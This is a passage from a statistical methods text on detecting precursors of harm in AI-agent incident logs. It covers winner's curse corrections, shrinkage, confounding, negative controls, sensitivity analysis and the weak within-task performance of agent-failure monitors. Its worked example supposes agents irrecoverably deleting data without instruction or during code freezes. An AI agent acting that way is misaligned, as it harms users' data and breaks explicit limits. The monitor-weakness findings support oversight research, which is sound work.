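The denominator is the chance of passing. If that chance is 90%, the estimate is too high by 0.2 standard errors on average. At 50% the excess is 0.8 standard errors, and at 20% it is 1.4. Weak effects are overestimated most because they rarely pass. Small samples increase the overestimate because they lower the chance of passing and increase $s$. With 400 discovery harms instead of 100, and a screen that lets through about the same share of unrelated signals, a true ratio of 1.5 would pass a little over half the time and would be estimated at about 1.7 when it did.

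Genetic data show the same pattern. *An empirical investigation into the impact of winner’s curse on estimates* divided data from the UK Biobank, a large health study, into thirds 100 times and looked for genetic variants associated with body mass index. When a variant passed the usual significance threshold, its estimated effect was up to five times its average over all 100 divisions. For the variants with the strongest evidence, the estimate was less than 25% above that average.

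Estimates can be inflated even without a threshold. Forde, Hemani and Ferguson (2023), in *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse*, distinguish the selection bias a threshold causes from ranking bias, which inflates the estimates of whichever signals rank highest. An analyst who reports only the "top five signals" therefore has the same problem.

### Reporting every held-out estimate

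The held-out harms played no part in the screen. Whatever happened in the discovery part, a signal with a true ratio of 3 still appears in 13.6 of the 100 held-out harms on average. The held-out count is therefore free of the winner's curse, as long as the analyst reports it for every signal carried forward. (Converting counts to ratios adds a slight upward bias, about 0.03 for a true ratio of 3.)

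If the analyst reports only the confirmed signals, the held-out test becomes a second screen. A signal needs 13 harms to pass, so its estimate can't be below 2.8. Signals with a true ratio of 3 that pass average 15.7 harms, which gives an estimate of about 3.5. In the last column of the table, confirmed signals with true ratios of 1, 1.5 and 2 would all have estimates of about 3, so the estimates are uninformative about which signals are stronger. Few signals that weak get confirmed, but a reader who sees only the confirmed list can't tell which ones they are.

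The held-out estimate is also imprecise. For a signal seen in 14 held-out harms, the estimated ratio is 3.1, with an exact 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 5.5. If the harms cluster in episodes, the interval should be based on the number of episodes instead of the number of harms, which makes it wider.

The analyst can gain some precision by using the discovery harms as well, but simply pooling the two halves would bring back part of the bias. Forde and colleagues mention an estimator by Bowden and Dudbridge that avoids this in genetic studies. For the worked example, the same idea takes a simple form. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be the numbers of discovery and held-out harms with the signal, and $t$ their total. The estimate replaces the held-out count with

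$$E(X_2 \mid X_1 + X_2 = t,\; X_1 \ge 10).$$

The calculation averages the held-out count over random splits of the $t$ harms into the two halves, keeping only splits that put at least 10 in the discovery half. For a signal seen in 27 harms, this gives 13.2, or a ratio of 2.9, regardless of how those harms were actually split. The held-out estimate alone would have been 2.1 with 17 harms in the discovery half and 10 in the held-out half, and 3.9 with the numbers reversed. This estimator also requires the analyst to report every signal carried forward.

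### Correcting for the threshold

Sometimes no held-out estimate exists, for example because the analyst tested a fixed list on the whole log. One solution is to calculate the likelihood of the data given that the signal passed. For a count $x$ and a threshold of 10 harms, the conditional likelihood of a true share $p$ is

$$L(p) = \frac{P_p(X = x)}{P_p(X \ge 10)}.$$

The analyst chooses the $p$ that maximizes this, which is the share for which signals that pass would average exactly $x$ harms. The ratio drops from 3.1 to 2.9 for a signal seen in 14 discovery harms, and from 2.6 to 2.0 for one seen in 12.

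The method fails for a signal seen in exactly 10 harms. The average among signals that pass is always above 10 and approaches 10 only as $p$ approaches zero, so the best-fitting ratio is zero. That would mean the signal never precedes harm, even though it appeared in twice as many harms as an unrelated signal would on average.

Geneticists use a version for approximately normal estimates. If $z$ is the estimate divided by its standard error, $\mu$ is the true value on the same scale, and the study keeps results with $|z| > c$, then

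$$L_c(\mu) = \frac{\varphi(z-\mu)}{\Phi(\mu-c) + \Phi(-\mu-c)}.$$

*Genetic architecture and biology of youth-onset type 2 diabetes* uses this likelihood both to correct its estimates and to calculate their confidence intervals. Forde and colleagues compared this type of correction with others and found that it often made estimates less accurate. In five of six analyses of real data, at least one of three estimators based on the likelihood had a larger mean squared error than the uncorrected estimates. This was mainly because they overcorrected results close to the threshold, like the signal seen in 10 harms.

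Another approach is to simulate the selection. Forde and colleagues' bootstrap method draws a new estimate for every variant around its observed value and ranks these new estimates. It then measures how far the top-ranked ones exceed the values they came from, and subtracts a smoothed version of that excess from the original estimates. This reduced the mean squared error by about 40% on average across the four datasets with many independent associations.

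### Shrinkage

The bootstrap uses the results for all variants, and so does shrinkage. If nearly all of the 400 signals appear in about 5% of harms, one that appears in 14% has probably been lucky, and its estimate should move towards the others. In the simplest version, true effects and chance errors both follow bell curves, with variances $\sigma_\theta^2$ and $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$. The best estimate then keeps a fraction

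$$\alpha = \frac{\sigma_\theta^2}{\sigma_\theta^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2}$$

of the signal's distance from the average. The analyst can estimate both variances from the data. Statisticians call this empirical Bayes, because the other signals provide the prior distribution that a Bayesian analysis needs.

Held-out data can also show how much to shrink an estimate. In *Improving Treatment Effect Estimators Through Experiment Splitting*, Coey and Cunningham (2019) divided each of 226 Facebook experiments in two and fitted a model that predicted the result in one part from the result in the other. The predictions had a 44% lower mean squared error than the unshrunk estimates. Most of the improvement came from adding the experiment's effects on other outcomes as predictors. An incident analyst could similarly try using a signal's share among near misses to help predict its share among harms.

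But a straight-line rule works badly in the worked example. The true shares of the 400 signals have a standard deviation of about 1.35 percentage points, while the chance error from using 100 harms has a standard deviation of about 2.2 points. The rule therefore keeps only 27% of each signal's distance from the average. That fraction is low because 390 of the signals are unrelated, and it shrinks the estimates for the ten real signals far too much.

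A better rule allows for two groups of signals. William DuMouchel designed one for drug safety in *Bayesian data mining in large frequency tables* (1999), using reports to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on 1,398 drugs and 952 adverse events. In tables of this size, most combinations of a drug and an event have one report or none. If chance would produce 0.01 reports and one arrives, the raw ratio of observed to expected reports is 100, but a single report is very weak evidence.

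DuMouchel's method works as follows:

1. For each combination, calculate the expected number of reports $E$ if the drug and the event were unrelated.
2. Treat the actual number $n$ as a Poisson count with mean $\lambda E$, where $\lambda$ is the ratio to estimate.
3. Assume that the values of $\lambda$ come from a mixture of two gamma distributions, which are flexible curves over the positive numbers. A share $\kappa$ of the values follows the first curve, with parameters $\alpha_1$ and $\beta_1$, and the rest follow the second, with parameters $\alpha_2$ and $\beta_2$.
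4. Choose the five parameters that best fit all combinations together.
5. Update this prior for each combination. The result is again a mixture, of $\text{Gamma}(\alpha_1+n,\beta_1+E)$ and $\text{Gamma}(\alpha_2+n,\beta_2+E)$, with more weight on the group that fits the count better.
6. Report the geometric mean of $\lambda$ under the updated distribution, and its 5th percentile as a cautious lower limit.

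The updated mean within each group is $(\alpha+n)/(\beta+E)$. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 2, one report where 0.01 were expected has a raw ratio of 100 but an updated mean of about 1.5. With 1,000 reports where 10 were expected, the raw ratio is also 100, but the updated mean is about 84. The formula moves ratios based on small counts much further towards the average than ratios based on large counts.

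The next table compares the corrections for a signal in the worked example. The last column assumes the analyst knows that 2.5% of signals have a ratio of 3 and the rest a ratio of 1, so it shows the best that a two-group method could do.

| Discovery harms with the signal | No correction | Conditional likelihood | Straight-line shrinkage | Two-group shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | 0 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
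| 12 | 2.6 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| 14 | 3.1 | 2.9 | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| 18 | 4.2 | 4.1 | 1.8 | 3.0 |

Two-group shrinkage needs no separate correction for the screen because it already uses the signal's exact count. If the count is known to be 14, knowing that it passed a threshold of 10 adds no information.

An operator's log, unlike drug reports, also records the harmless sessions. The closest precedent is probably *Drug Adverse Event Detection in Health Plan Data* (2013), in which Brown, Petronis and colleagues applied DuMouchel's method to records of 3.4 million members of US health plans. They calculated the expected number of diagnoses from the days on which members weren't taking the drug. The average ratio of observed to expected diagnoses was about 1.5, so the method shrank estimates towards 1.5 rather than 1. Brown and colleagues were unsure whether this was justified. An incident analyst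 would face the same question if, say, harmful sessions were longer and so showed more signals of every kind.

The usual calculation treats the prior's fitted parameters as known, which makes the final uncertainty look too small. *An Old Look at Empirical Bayes* (2026) makes this criticism, though it praises DuMouchel's method. A full Bayesian analysis avoids the problem by giving the parameters their own distribution. The choice of two gamma curves for the prior also affects the estimate. According to *A Review of Statistical Methods for Spontaneous Reporting System Data Mining* (2026), models with fewer assumptions about the prior's shape estimate strength better but detect signals about equally well.

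A larger problem for incident logs is that they contain few real signals. Forde and colleagues suggest that empirical Bayes and bootstrap corrections need at least 30 independent significant signals to be reliably better than no correction. In one diabetes dataset, 31 variants passed the threshold but represented only one or two independent associations, and every correction increased the error. The worked example carries forward 20 signals, of which about nine are real. An analyst with so few signals should report the held-out estimates as the main result and use shrinkage as a check on them.

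### Matching the correction to the purpose

The best correction also depends on what the estimate is for. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, studied companies that test several versions of a product on randomly chosen users and adopt the one with the best result. They distinguish three aims: predicting how the chosen version will perform, estimating the performance of the version that is truly best, and minimizing regret, which is the performance lost by not choosing the best version. The three are related by an identity:

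$$\underbrace{(\hat\mu_{\text{chosen}} - \mu_{\text{chosen}})}_{\text{error for the chosen}} - \underbrace{(\hat\mu_{\text{chosen}} - \mu_{\text{best}})}_{\text{error for the best}} = \underbrace{\mu_{\text{best}} - \mu_{\text{chosen}}}_{\text{regret}}.$$

Unless the chosen version really is the best, no single estimate can be right for both.

The paper's main simulations compared two versions on 20 to 100 users, with 20,000 simulated experiments for each setting. The table shows which method the paper recommends for each aim. Cross-fitting chooses the winner on one half of the data and estimates its value on the other, then swaps the halves and averages the two estimates.

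| Aim | No true difference | Difference of 0.2 to 0.5 standard deviations | Difference of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least bias for the chosen version | Cross-fitting | Cross-fitting | No correction |
| Least bias for the best version | Cross-fitting | Bootstrap | No correction |
| Least regret | Doesn't matter | No correction | No correction |

The next simulation imitated a commercial testing platform, with 2 to 10 versions, 5,700 users, yes-or-no outcomes, and no true effect in 82% of versions. Cross-fitting had the least bias when there were few versions, but shrinkage and the bootstrap matched it as the number grew. Shrinkage had the lowest mean squared error with few versions, but the bootstrap's error was lower with more. Choosing by the uncorrected results gave the least regret throughout, because it used all the data for the choice.

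The identity doesn't depend on randomization, so the three aims remain distinct for an incident log. An operator who can watch only one signal and wants the strongest should rank signals of similar frequency by their uncorrected counts in all 200 harms. To predict how many harms that signal will catch next year, the operator needs a held-out or shrunken estimate. The warning about intervals probably applies here too. The intervals from sample splitting contained the true value less often than they should have when outcomes were yes-or-no and samples were small, so there is reason to use exact binomial intervals for 100 harms.

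The ranking of the methods transfers less well. The simulations select one winner from at most ten versions, while the analyst selects every signal above a threshold from 400 candidates. The yes-or-no outcomes in the simulations are also common, unlike the harms studied here. Each user sees only one version, but one session can show several signals. A randomized experiment estimates the effects of the versions, whereas a log gives only associations, which hidden bias may distort.

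### From a risk ratio to an alarm

An operator who has a reasonable estimate of the ratio can work out what would happen if the system flagged every session with the signal. Let $f$ be the share of sessions with the signal, $R$ its risk ratio, and $\pi$ the overall probability of harm. The flagged sessions contain a share $c$ of the harms, and each of them ends in harm with probability $h$:

$$c = \frac{fR}{fR + 1 - f}, \qquad h = \frac{\pi c}{f}.$$

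With a ratio of 3, flagging 5% of sessions catches 13.6% of harms, and about one flagged session in 3,700 ends in harm. For the signal with 14 held-out harms, the interval for the ratio is 1.6 to 5.5, so flagging could catch from 8% to 22% of harms, and from one in 6,400 to one in 2,200 flagged sessions could end in harm.

Whether to act on a signal depends on how common the harm is as well as on the ratio. If harm occurred in one session in 100 instead of one in 10,000, then with the same ratio of 3, one flagged session in 37 would end in harm, and stopping every flagged session might be sensible.

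A check is worth running if it costs less than the harm it prevents on average. Suppose a harm costs \$50,000 and an extra check, such as a second model reviewing each destructive command, prevents half of these harms. The check is then worth \$50,000 × 0.5 / 3,667, or about \$6.80, in a flagged session and about \$2.30 in a session without the signal. A \$5 check should therefore run only in flagged sessions. A \$1 check should run in every session and a \$10 check in none, so the signal affects neither decision. In general, a signal with a ratio of 3 affects the decision only if the cost of the check is within a threefold range.

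The winner's curse can lead the analyst to overestimate the ratio and spend more on a check than it is worth. If the true ratio is 1.5 and the analyst reports 3, the \$5 check will run in sessions where it is worth only about \$3.70.

An alarm that stops the session until a person approves it is much more expensive. If each stop costs \$20 in staff time and delay, and stopping always prevents the harm, the alarm is justified only if the harm would cost at least \$73,000. People would also have to approve about 3,700 harmless sessions for each one that needed stopping, and they would probably start approving them without looking. One signal of this strength can therefore justify a cheap automatic check, but it rarely justifies an alarm.

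Combining several signals might work better than using one. Suppose the analyst has confirmed five of the ten real signals, they occur independently in ordinary sessions, and their effects multiply. About 2.3% of sessions then show at least two of the five, and these sessions contain 14% of the harms. One signal catches about as many harms but flags more than twice as many sessions. With the combined rule, one flagged session in 1,600 ends in harm. But "at least two of five" is a new candidate signal, and its strength depends on assumptions that the earlier tests didn't check, so it needs its own test on new harms.

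Other signals justify only further study, including those that failed confirmation and those whose interval includes ratios too low to make the check worthwhile. Drug regulators use their estimates mainly to decide what to study further. According to Brown and colleagues, the FDA looks for a lower limit of at least 2 on the 90% interval of the shrunken ratio, and meeting this standard justifies only an investigation. The signal with 14 held-out harms would not meet it, since its lower limit is about 1.8 even without shrinkage.

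Removing a signal requires different evidence from checking the sessions that show it. About 27 of the 200 harms occur in sessions with one real signal, and a perfect check of those sessions could prevent all 27, whether or not the signal causes harm. If the signal is access to live credentials, the operator could remove that access instead. About nine of the 27 harms would still be expected if these sessions had the same risk as sessions without the signal, so removing access could prevent at most about 18. It would prevent none if agents tend to get credentials for work that is dangerous anyway.

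## Biases that replication does not remove

Live credentials might precede deletions only because agents get them for work that would be dangerous even without them. Testing on held-out data protects against chance patterns, but it can't reveal a bias like this, because the same kind of dangerous work appears in both parts of the log.

Let $\beta$ be the logarithm of a signal's true risk ratio, $b$ the bias, and $e_1$ and $e_2$ the chance errors in the discovery and held-out parts. The two estimates are then

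$$\hat\beta_1 = \beta + b + e_1, \qquad \hat\beta_2 = \beta + b + e_2.$$

A random split makes $e_1$ and $e_2$ independent, and more data makes both smaller, but neither changes the bias $b$. Suppose a signal is unrelated to harm, but a bias makes it appear to triple the risk. In the worked example, it has a 55% chance of passing both the screen and the held-out test, the same as a signal that really triples the risk. Without the bias, its chance would be about one in 24,000. With 400 harms instead of 200, the biased signal's chance rises to about 92%. Testing on a later period or another operator's log helps only if the bias is different there.

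Some biases create false precursors by making harm appear to follow the signal more often than it does. Confounding is less damaging to prediction because harm really does follow the signal more often, though because of some other factor, so the signal can still serve as a warning.

### Harms that someone has to notice

A harm enters the log only if a person or a program notices it. Suppose a second model reviews every session that shows a signal and finds 90% of the harms in them. For all other sessions, the operator relies on complaints and learns of only 30%. If the true risk is the same in both groups, the logged rate of harm will be three times as high in sessions with the signal. Another operator that reviews its sessions this way, with the same detection rates, will find the same ratio.

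Automated monitoring of AI services has considerable gaps. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, analyzed incidents at Microsoft from June 2020 to February 2024. People rather than monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in other cloud services. Users were often the ones who noticed invalid output, such as nonsensical answers. The monitoring was also less varied, with about 26 distinct monitors per 100 monitor-reported incidents, compared with 74 for other services.

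These figures come from one company, and most of the serious incidents were slow performance or failed deployments. They also can't measure how many incidents went unnoticed. Sidhu and colleagues point out that companies may be unable to detect harms with diffuse effects, in which case they depend entirely on reports from the people affected.

Incident reports are selective, including those in held-out data. A user who has twice told an agent to stop is probably watching and will notice a deletion immediately. Another user may find the files missing a month later and blame a colleague. If deletions are equally common in both groups, but watchful users report 60% of them and others report 30%, repeated stop commands will seem to double the risk.

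The analyst can check for monitoring bias by using only harms that were discovered independently of the signal. Suppose customers reported 77 of the 200 harms without help from a monitor, about the same share as people reported at Microsoft. A single test on those 77 has 84% power for a signal that triples the risk, a modest loss from the 99.5% with all 200. But this doesn't help with signals that make customers more watchful. For those, the analyst needs a record that doesn't depend on anyone's attention, such as an automatic comparison of each database before and after the session.

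### Labels that contain the signal

Earlier sections recommended hiding the outcome from whoever records the signals. Hiding the signals from whoever judges the harm is harder, because sometimes nobody can judge the harm without knowing about them.

In the worked example, a deletion counts as a harm only if the agent had no instruction to touch the data. This definition would bias a test of code freezes as a candidate signal, because every deletion during a freeze breaks an instruction. Without a freeze, a reviewer has to decide whether a vague request to "clean up the project" covered the deleted table. If reviewers count all irrecoverable deletions during freezes but only a third of the others, a freeze will seem to triple the risk even if agents delete equally often with and without one. A better definition would count every irrecoverable deletion that the data's owner wanted undone, whatever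 the instructions were.

An alarm can cause the same problem if the operator treats its output as a record of harm. At Microsoft, 11.0% of the incidents that monitors detected in generative AI services were false alarms, compared with 3.8% in other services. Suppose all 200 harms in the example came from a monitor with the 11.0% rate, and that this monitor reacts to repeated failed commands. Then 22 of the harms are false alarms, and all 22 show repeated failed commands, as do about 9 of the 178 real harms. The estimated ratio is about 3.5, even though the signal is unrelated to harm. A person should therefore verify each harm before it enters the table.

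### Confounding

Confounding occurs when a third factor is related to both the signal and the harm. In the table below, a tenth of sessions are data migrations, which are six times as risky as other work. Agents also have live credentials far more often during migrations.

| | Migrations | Other work | All sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 200,000 | 1,800,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Share with live credentials | 32% | 2% | 5% |
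| Harms | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| Expected harms with live credentials | 25.6 | 2.4 | 28 |
| Risk with live credentials, per 10,000 | 4.0 | 0.67 | 2.8 |
| Risk without them, per 10,000 | 4.0 | 0.67 | 0.9 |
| Risk ratio | 1 | 1 | 3.1 |

Live credentials make no difference to the risk within either kind of work, even though they appear to triple it overall. They are still a precursor that an operator who knows nothing else about a session could use as a warning. But removing them would not prevent any harms, and an operator who already knows the task learns nothing more from them. Flagging all migrations would catch 40% of the harms, whereas flagging live credentials catches 14%.

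If the log records the task, the analyst can correct for it by changing the number of harms expected to show the signal. Instead of 5% of all 200 harms, the analyst uses the signal's ordinary share in each kind of work:

$$\sum_g n_g s_g = 80 \times 0.32 + 120 \times 0.02 = 28.$$

Here $n_g$ is the number of harms in task group $g$, and $s_g$ is the share of harmless sessions in that group that show the signal. The signal appears in 28 harms, as many as expected. If credentials tripled the risk within each kind of work, they would appear in about 54 harms.

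The correction works only for recorded factors. *COSMOS-E*, a guide to reviewing observational studies of the causes of disease, warns that all such adjustments assume there is no unmeasured confounding, and that this is often unlikely. It also warns against matching on a factor on the path from cause to effect. If credentials cause deletions by allowing destructive commands, comparing only sessions with destructive commands would hide the effect.

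### Predicting the task or the run

Research on predicting agent failures has largely overlooked this kind of confounding. Published monitors often reach an AUROC between 0.85 and 0.94 when researchers pool runs of many tasks. In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) asked how much of this performance comes from recognizing hard tasks.

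In one example, an agent attempted two programming tasks ten times each. It solved one task nine times and the other once. A predictor that scores every run by its task's failure rate, using nothing from the run itself, has an AUROC of 0.90 across all 20 runs. Within either task, its AUROC is exactly 0.50, because all ten runs get the same score.

To measure the effect on a large scale, they used collections in which the same model had attempted the same task several times.

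| Collection | Runs | Tasks | Models | Runs that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent (programming) | 80,036 | 3,591 | 3 | 83% |
| SWE-rebench (programming) | 67,074 | 6,306 | 1 | 52% |
| LiveClawBench (ten domains) | 6,834 | 134 | 17 | 58% |
| Latent Programming Horizons | 10,000 | 500 | 2 | not given |

The AUROC compares every failed run with every successful one. Let $w$ be the share of those pairs in which both runs come from the same model and task. The pooled score is then

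$$A_{\text{pool}} = w\,A_{\text{within}} + (1-w)\,A_{\text{cross}}.$$

In these collections $w$ was below 0.07%, so the pooled score barely measures whether a monitor can distinguish a good run from a bad run of the same task. On the SWE-agent runs, a predictor that used only the failure rate for each combination of model and task had a pooled AUROC of 0.945 but a within-task AUROC of 0.500.

That predictor needs the results of other attempts at the same task, which an operator often won't have. One that used only the task text and the software project's name reached about 0.60 on the SWE-agent runs and 0.62 on SWE-rebench. On LiveClawBench, however, difficulty level and domain alone gave 0.826.

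Monitors that read the run did much worse within tasks. On the SWE-agent runs, the within-task AUROC was 0.517 after two turns, 0.543 after five and 0.653 after twenty. On SWE-rebench it stayed at about 0.50 through twenty turns. Simple classifiers trained on the internal activations of the two models in the last collection averaged 0.509 and 0.513. The failures of weaker models were easier to predict. Of the 17 models on LiveClawBench, the weakest had a within-task AUROC of 0.832, and the two strongest were below 0.5.

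Holding out whole tasks, as Pan and colleagues did, doesn't solve this problem, because a monitor can still learn to recognize hard tasks. Esfandyaridoulabi and his coauthors also held out whole tasks, and their pooled scores were still well above their within-task scores.

These results concern failures to complete tasks, mostly programming tasks, so they don't show that early warnings of harm are impossible. A within-task AUROC of 0.54 may also be more useful than it sounds. In the worked example, a signal that triples the risk has the same AUROC. That would be far too weak for stopping runs to save computation, which required 0.84 to 0.93 in one of the study's simulations, but it might justify a check that takes few resources when the harm is rare and serious.

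### Comparing within the same task

An operator can adapt the within-task method by comparing each harmful session with harmless sessions that used the same model for the same kind of task. With a risk of one in 10,000, few tasks will have several harms, but the operator can compare each harmful session with dozens of harmless ones. The operator could also repeat the task in a sandbox, though 10,000 repeated migrations would produce only about four harms.

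Defining "same task" too broadly leaves risky and safe work mixed, but defining it too narrowly makes most signals untestable because they will be either present in all the sessions being compared or absent from all of them. For example, if every migration required live credentials, comparing migrations would provide no evidence about credentials as a warning sign.

A signal that only identifies difficult or dangerous tasks can still be useful, because the operator knows the task before the agent starts and can restrict the agent's permissions, assign a better model or have a person supervise. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found a similar benefit when they replayed recorded runs with a limited number of tokens, the units of text a model processes. With two million tokens, choosing tasks by their estimated chance of success and token use solved 162 tasks, while cycling through all tasks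 solved 53. In a separate comparison on 250 tasks, adding an early monitor to this kind of selection did not improve results.

### Negative controls

Some confounders are unrecorded, so the analyst can't compare sessions that share the same value of them. Negative controls provide an indirect check. According to Bots, Schultze and colleagues (2026), in *Negative controls and how to use them*, a control used to detect bias must have no causal connection to the outcome and must be open to the same biases as the factor under study. If such a control appears to raise the risk of the outcome, something is wrong with the comparison.

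In drug-safety research, an earlier study of British medical records found that patients on sertraline and similar antidepressants had more bleeding in the upper digestive tract, with an odds ratio of 2.4. Schuemie, Ryan and colleagues (2014), in *Interpreting observational studies*, repeated the analysis for sertraline on American records and got 2.2, also highly significant. By ordinary standards, this was a successful replication. They then ran the same analysis on 46 drugs that nobody believes cause such bleeding, and 33 of them also appeared to be significantly harmful.

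They did the same for two other study designs. One was a cohort study of liver injury and isoniazid, a tuberculosis drug. The other, a self-controlled study of sertraline, compared periods with and without the drug in the same patient.

| Design | Control drugs tested | Significant at first | Significant after calibration | Average bias $\mu$ | Spread of bias $\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohort (isoniazid) | 34 | 17 | 2 | −0.05 | 0.54 |
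| Case-control (sertraline) | 46 | 33 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| Self-controlled (sertraline) | 46 | 33 | 3 | 0.79 | 0.28 |

The self-controlled design is the medical counterpart of comparing runs of the same task. It removes every fixed difference between patients, but 72% of its controls were still significant. Patients may, for example, take more drugs of every kind in months when they are ill. Comparing runs of the same task can have the same weakness if users do several unusual things at once when a session is already going wrong.

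### Calibrating p-values

The calibration in the table uses the controls to estimate how large the bias usually is. Let $y_i$ be the logarithm of the estimated ratio for control $i$, and $\tau_i$ its standard error. The method assumes that

$$y_i \sim N(\theta_i, \tau_i^2), \qquad \theta_i \sim N(\mu, \sigma^2),$$

where $\theta_i$ is the bias for that control. After estimating $\mu$ and $\sigma$ from all the controls, the analyst compares the new estimate $y$, whose standard error is $\tau$, with this distribution instead of with zero. For a signal that appears to raise the risk, the one-sided p-value becomes

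$$p = 1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{y-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\tau^2}}\right).$$

For isoniazid, the calibrated two-sided p-value was 0.01, so the association with liver injury remained significant after calibration. For sertraline, the calibrated p-values were 0.71 and 0.84 in the two designs, so its apparent effect was no larger than those found for drugs assumed to have no effect.

Schuemie and colleagues also estimated how such biases would affect 4,970 published studies. If the biases averaged zero with a standard deviation of 0.25, at least 54% of the significant results would no longer be significant. That number depends on the assumed spread of the biases, which nobody measured in those studies.

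If 40 control signals in the worked example had an average log ratio of 0.3 and a spread ($\sigma$) of 0.3, the p-value of a signal seen in 14 of the 100 held-out harms would rise from 0.0005 to 0.023. Collecting more harms reduces $\tau$ but not $\sigma$, so even with unlimited data, a signal with a ratio of 3 would have a calibrated p-value of about 0.004, above the 0.0025 threshold for testing 20 signals.

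Critics of empirical calibration simulated a case in which all the controls had a strong bias and the drug under study had almost none, so calibration hid real effects. Schuemie, Hripcsak and colleagues replied in *Robust empirical calibration of p-values using observational data* that real controls vary far more than the simulated ones, and that a researcher who saw such strong bias would abandon the analysis. They accept that calibration can miss many real effects, but attribute this to the quality of the data and the design. In a crude comparison of two painkillers, no ratio between 0.6 and 2.1 could be significant after calibration, however large the sample. After they matched similar patients, the controls showed little bias and calibration barely changed the p-values.

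They also recommend testing the method by calibrating each control with all the others. About 5% of the controls should then be significant. Passing this test shows that the controls resemble one another, but the signal under study may still have a different kind of bias.

### What could serve as a control in an AI log

An AI log has many signals and one harm, so the simplest controls are other signals. Similarly, in drug research, *Risk of aortic aneurysm and dissection following exposure to fluoroquinolones, common antibiotics* used 38 substances as controls, including an antihistamine and an acne treatment, to study a single disease of the aorta.

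The customer's billing currency, the user's browser and the color theme of the interface might be useful negative controls, because they differ between customers and kinds of work but are very unlikely to make an agent delete data. The last digit of a session number would be a poor control. It can't cause a deletion, but it is also unrelated to customers, tasks and monitoring, so its bias would be zero whatever was wrong with the log. The analyst would need several dozen controls for calibration, and would have to choose them before seeing how common they are among the harms.

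Such controls test for causation. If customers who pay in euros happen to do riskier work, paying in euros is a real precursor even though it doesn't cause the harm. Calibrating against such controls would weaken the evidence for other signals that mark the same customers. This is right for an operator who wants to know which causes to remove, but an operator who only wants an alarm could lose useful warnings.

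The operator can create a control for detection bias. Suppose reviewers look more closely at sessions with a certain signal. The operator could send a random 5% of all sessions to the same review. Random selection is unrelated to harm, so if these sessions account for 13.6% of the recorded harms instead of 5%, closer review alone triples the number found. If recorded harms are also three times as common in sessions with the signal as in sessions without it, closer review would explain the whole association.

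The analyst can also use as a control an outcome that the warning sign could not plausibly affect. *Double Negative Control Inference in Test-Negative Design Studies of Vaccine Effectiveness* describes a study in which vaccinated older people had fewer hospital admissions during the flu season. The association was nearly the same before the season, when the vaccine was unlikely to be the cause, so the vaccinated people were probably healthier to begin with. In an AI log, the analyst could check whether live credentials also predict network outages at an outside provider. If they do, the reason may be that sessions with credentials are longer or more closely watched.

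The log may be biased even if a negative control gives a clean result. Two opposite biases can cancel out in the control, and a small bias there may accompany a large one in the association of interest (Penning de Vries and Groenwold, 2023, *Negative controls*). With only 200 harms, the analyst may also miss a bias in any single control.

### How much hidden bias would explain the result

Sensitivity analysis asks how strong a hidden bias would have to be to produce the observed result. The statistician Paul Rosenbaum's version uses one number, $\Gamma$ (gamma). Pair each harmful session with a harmless one that matches it on everything recorded, and keep the pairs in which exactly one of the two shows the signal. If the signal has no effect and there is no hidden bias, it is equally likely to be in either session. $\Gamma$ is the largest factor by which a hidden difference could change those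 odds, so that

$$\frac{1}{\Gamma} \le \frac{P(\text{the harmful session has the signal})}{P(\text{the harmless session has the signal})} \le \Gamma.$$

In the worst case, the harmful session is the one with the signal with probability $\Gamma/(1+\Gamma)$.

With one comparison session for each of the 200 harms, a typical real signal gives about 35 such pairs, and the harmful session has the signal in 26 of them. The largest p-value that a given $\Gamma$ allows is

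$$p_\Gamma = \sum_{k=26}^{35} \binom{35}{k} \left(\frac{\Gamma}{1+\Gamma}\right)^{k} \left(\frac{1}{1+\Gamma}\right)^{35-k}.$$

The worst-case p-value is 0.003 for $\Gamma = 1$, which means no hidden bias, and 0.058 for $\Gamma = 1.5$. It reaches 0.05 at $\Gamma \approx 1.46$, the result's sensitivity value. A hidden difference that multiplied the odds by 1.5 could therefore explain the result.

The result is more robust with thousands of comparison sessions. An unrelated signal that ordinarily appears in 5% of sessions could then appear in at most a fraction $5\Gamma/(5\Gamma+95)$ of the harms. For a signal seen in 27 of the 200 harms, the sensitivity value rises to about 2.0.

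Whether a sensitivity value of 2.0 is reassuring depends on what is missing from the log. In the migration example, the odds of having live credentials are 23 times as high in migrations as in other work, so a value of 2.0 would offer little protection if nobody had recorded the task. But the calculation assumes the worst case, a hidden factor that almost perfectly predicts which session ends in harm. A weaker factor would have to change the odds of the signal by a factor of much more than 2 to explain the result.

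### Splitting when the test allows for hidden bias

Splitting a sample usually lowers power, but it can raise power when the test must allow for hidden bias. Bekerman and colleagues simulated 1,000 people, a random half of whom received a treatment, and measured 500 outcomes. The treatment raised ten outcomes by one standard deviation and did not affect the rest. They required results to stay significant even with hidden bias of $\Gamma = 3.5$. Testing all 500 outcomes on the full sample with a Bonferroni correction had a power of about 0.16. Selecting outcomes on a fifth of the sample and testing them on the rest had a power of about 0.24.

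Splitting helps here because unaffected outcomes almost never look strong enough to survive so much bias. The selection step removes nearly all of them, so the final test needs only a small correction. The simulated data contained no hidden bias, so the result concerns the power to find real effects under a strict standard. According to the paper, this simple form of splitting often does worse than a full-sample test when there are fewer outcomes or the required $\Gamma$ is small.

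Their study had one treatment and many outcomes, so a single set of matched pairs and a single $\Gamma$ can serve for every outcome. An incident log has many signals and one harm, so each signal needs its own comparison, and a $\Gamma$ that is plausible for live credentials may be far too low or too high for repeated instructions. The number of harms also limits the evidence for every signal.

Splitting can still produce a gain. The next table applies the bound for many comparison sessions to the worked example, where the signals again have no actual hidden bias. A signal passes the screen with 10 discovery harms in the first row and 11 in the others.

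| $\Gamma$ allowed | Whole log: harms needed | Real signals found, of 10 | Split log: held-out harms needed | Real signals found, of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 of 200 | 7.8 | 13 of 100 | 5.5 |
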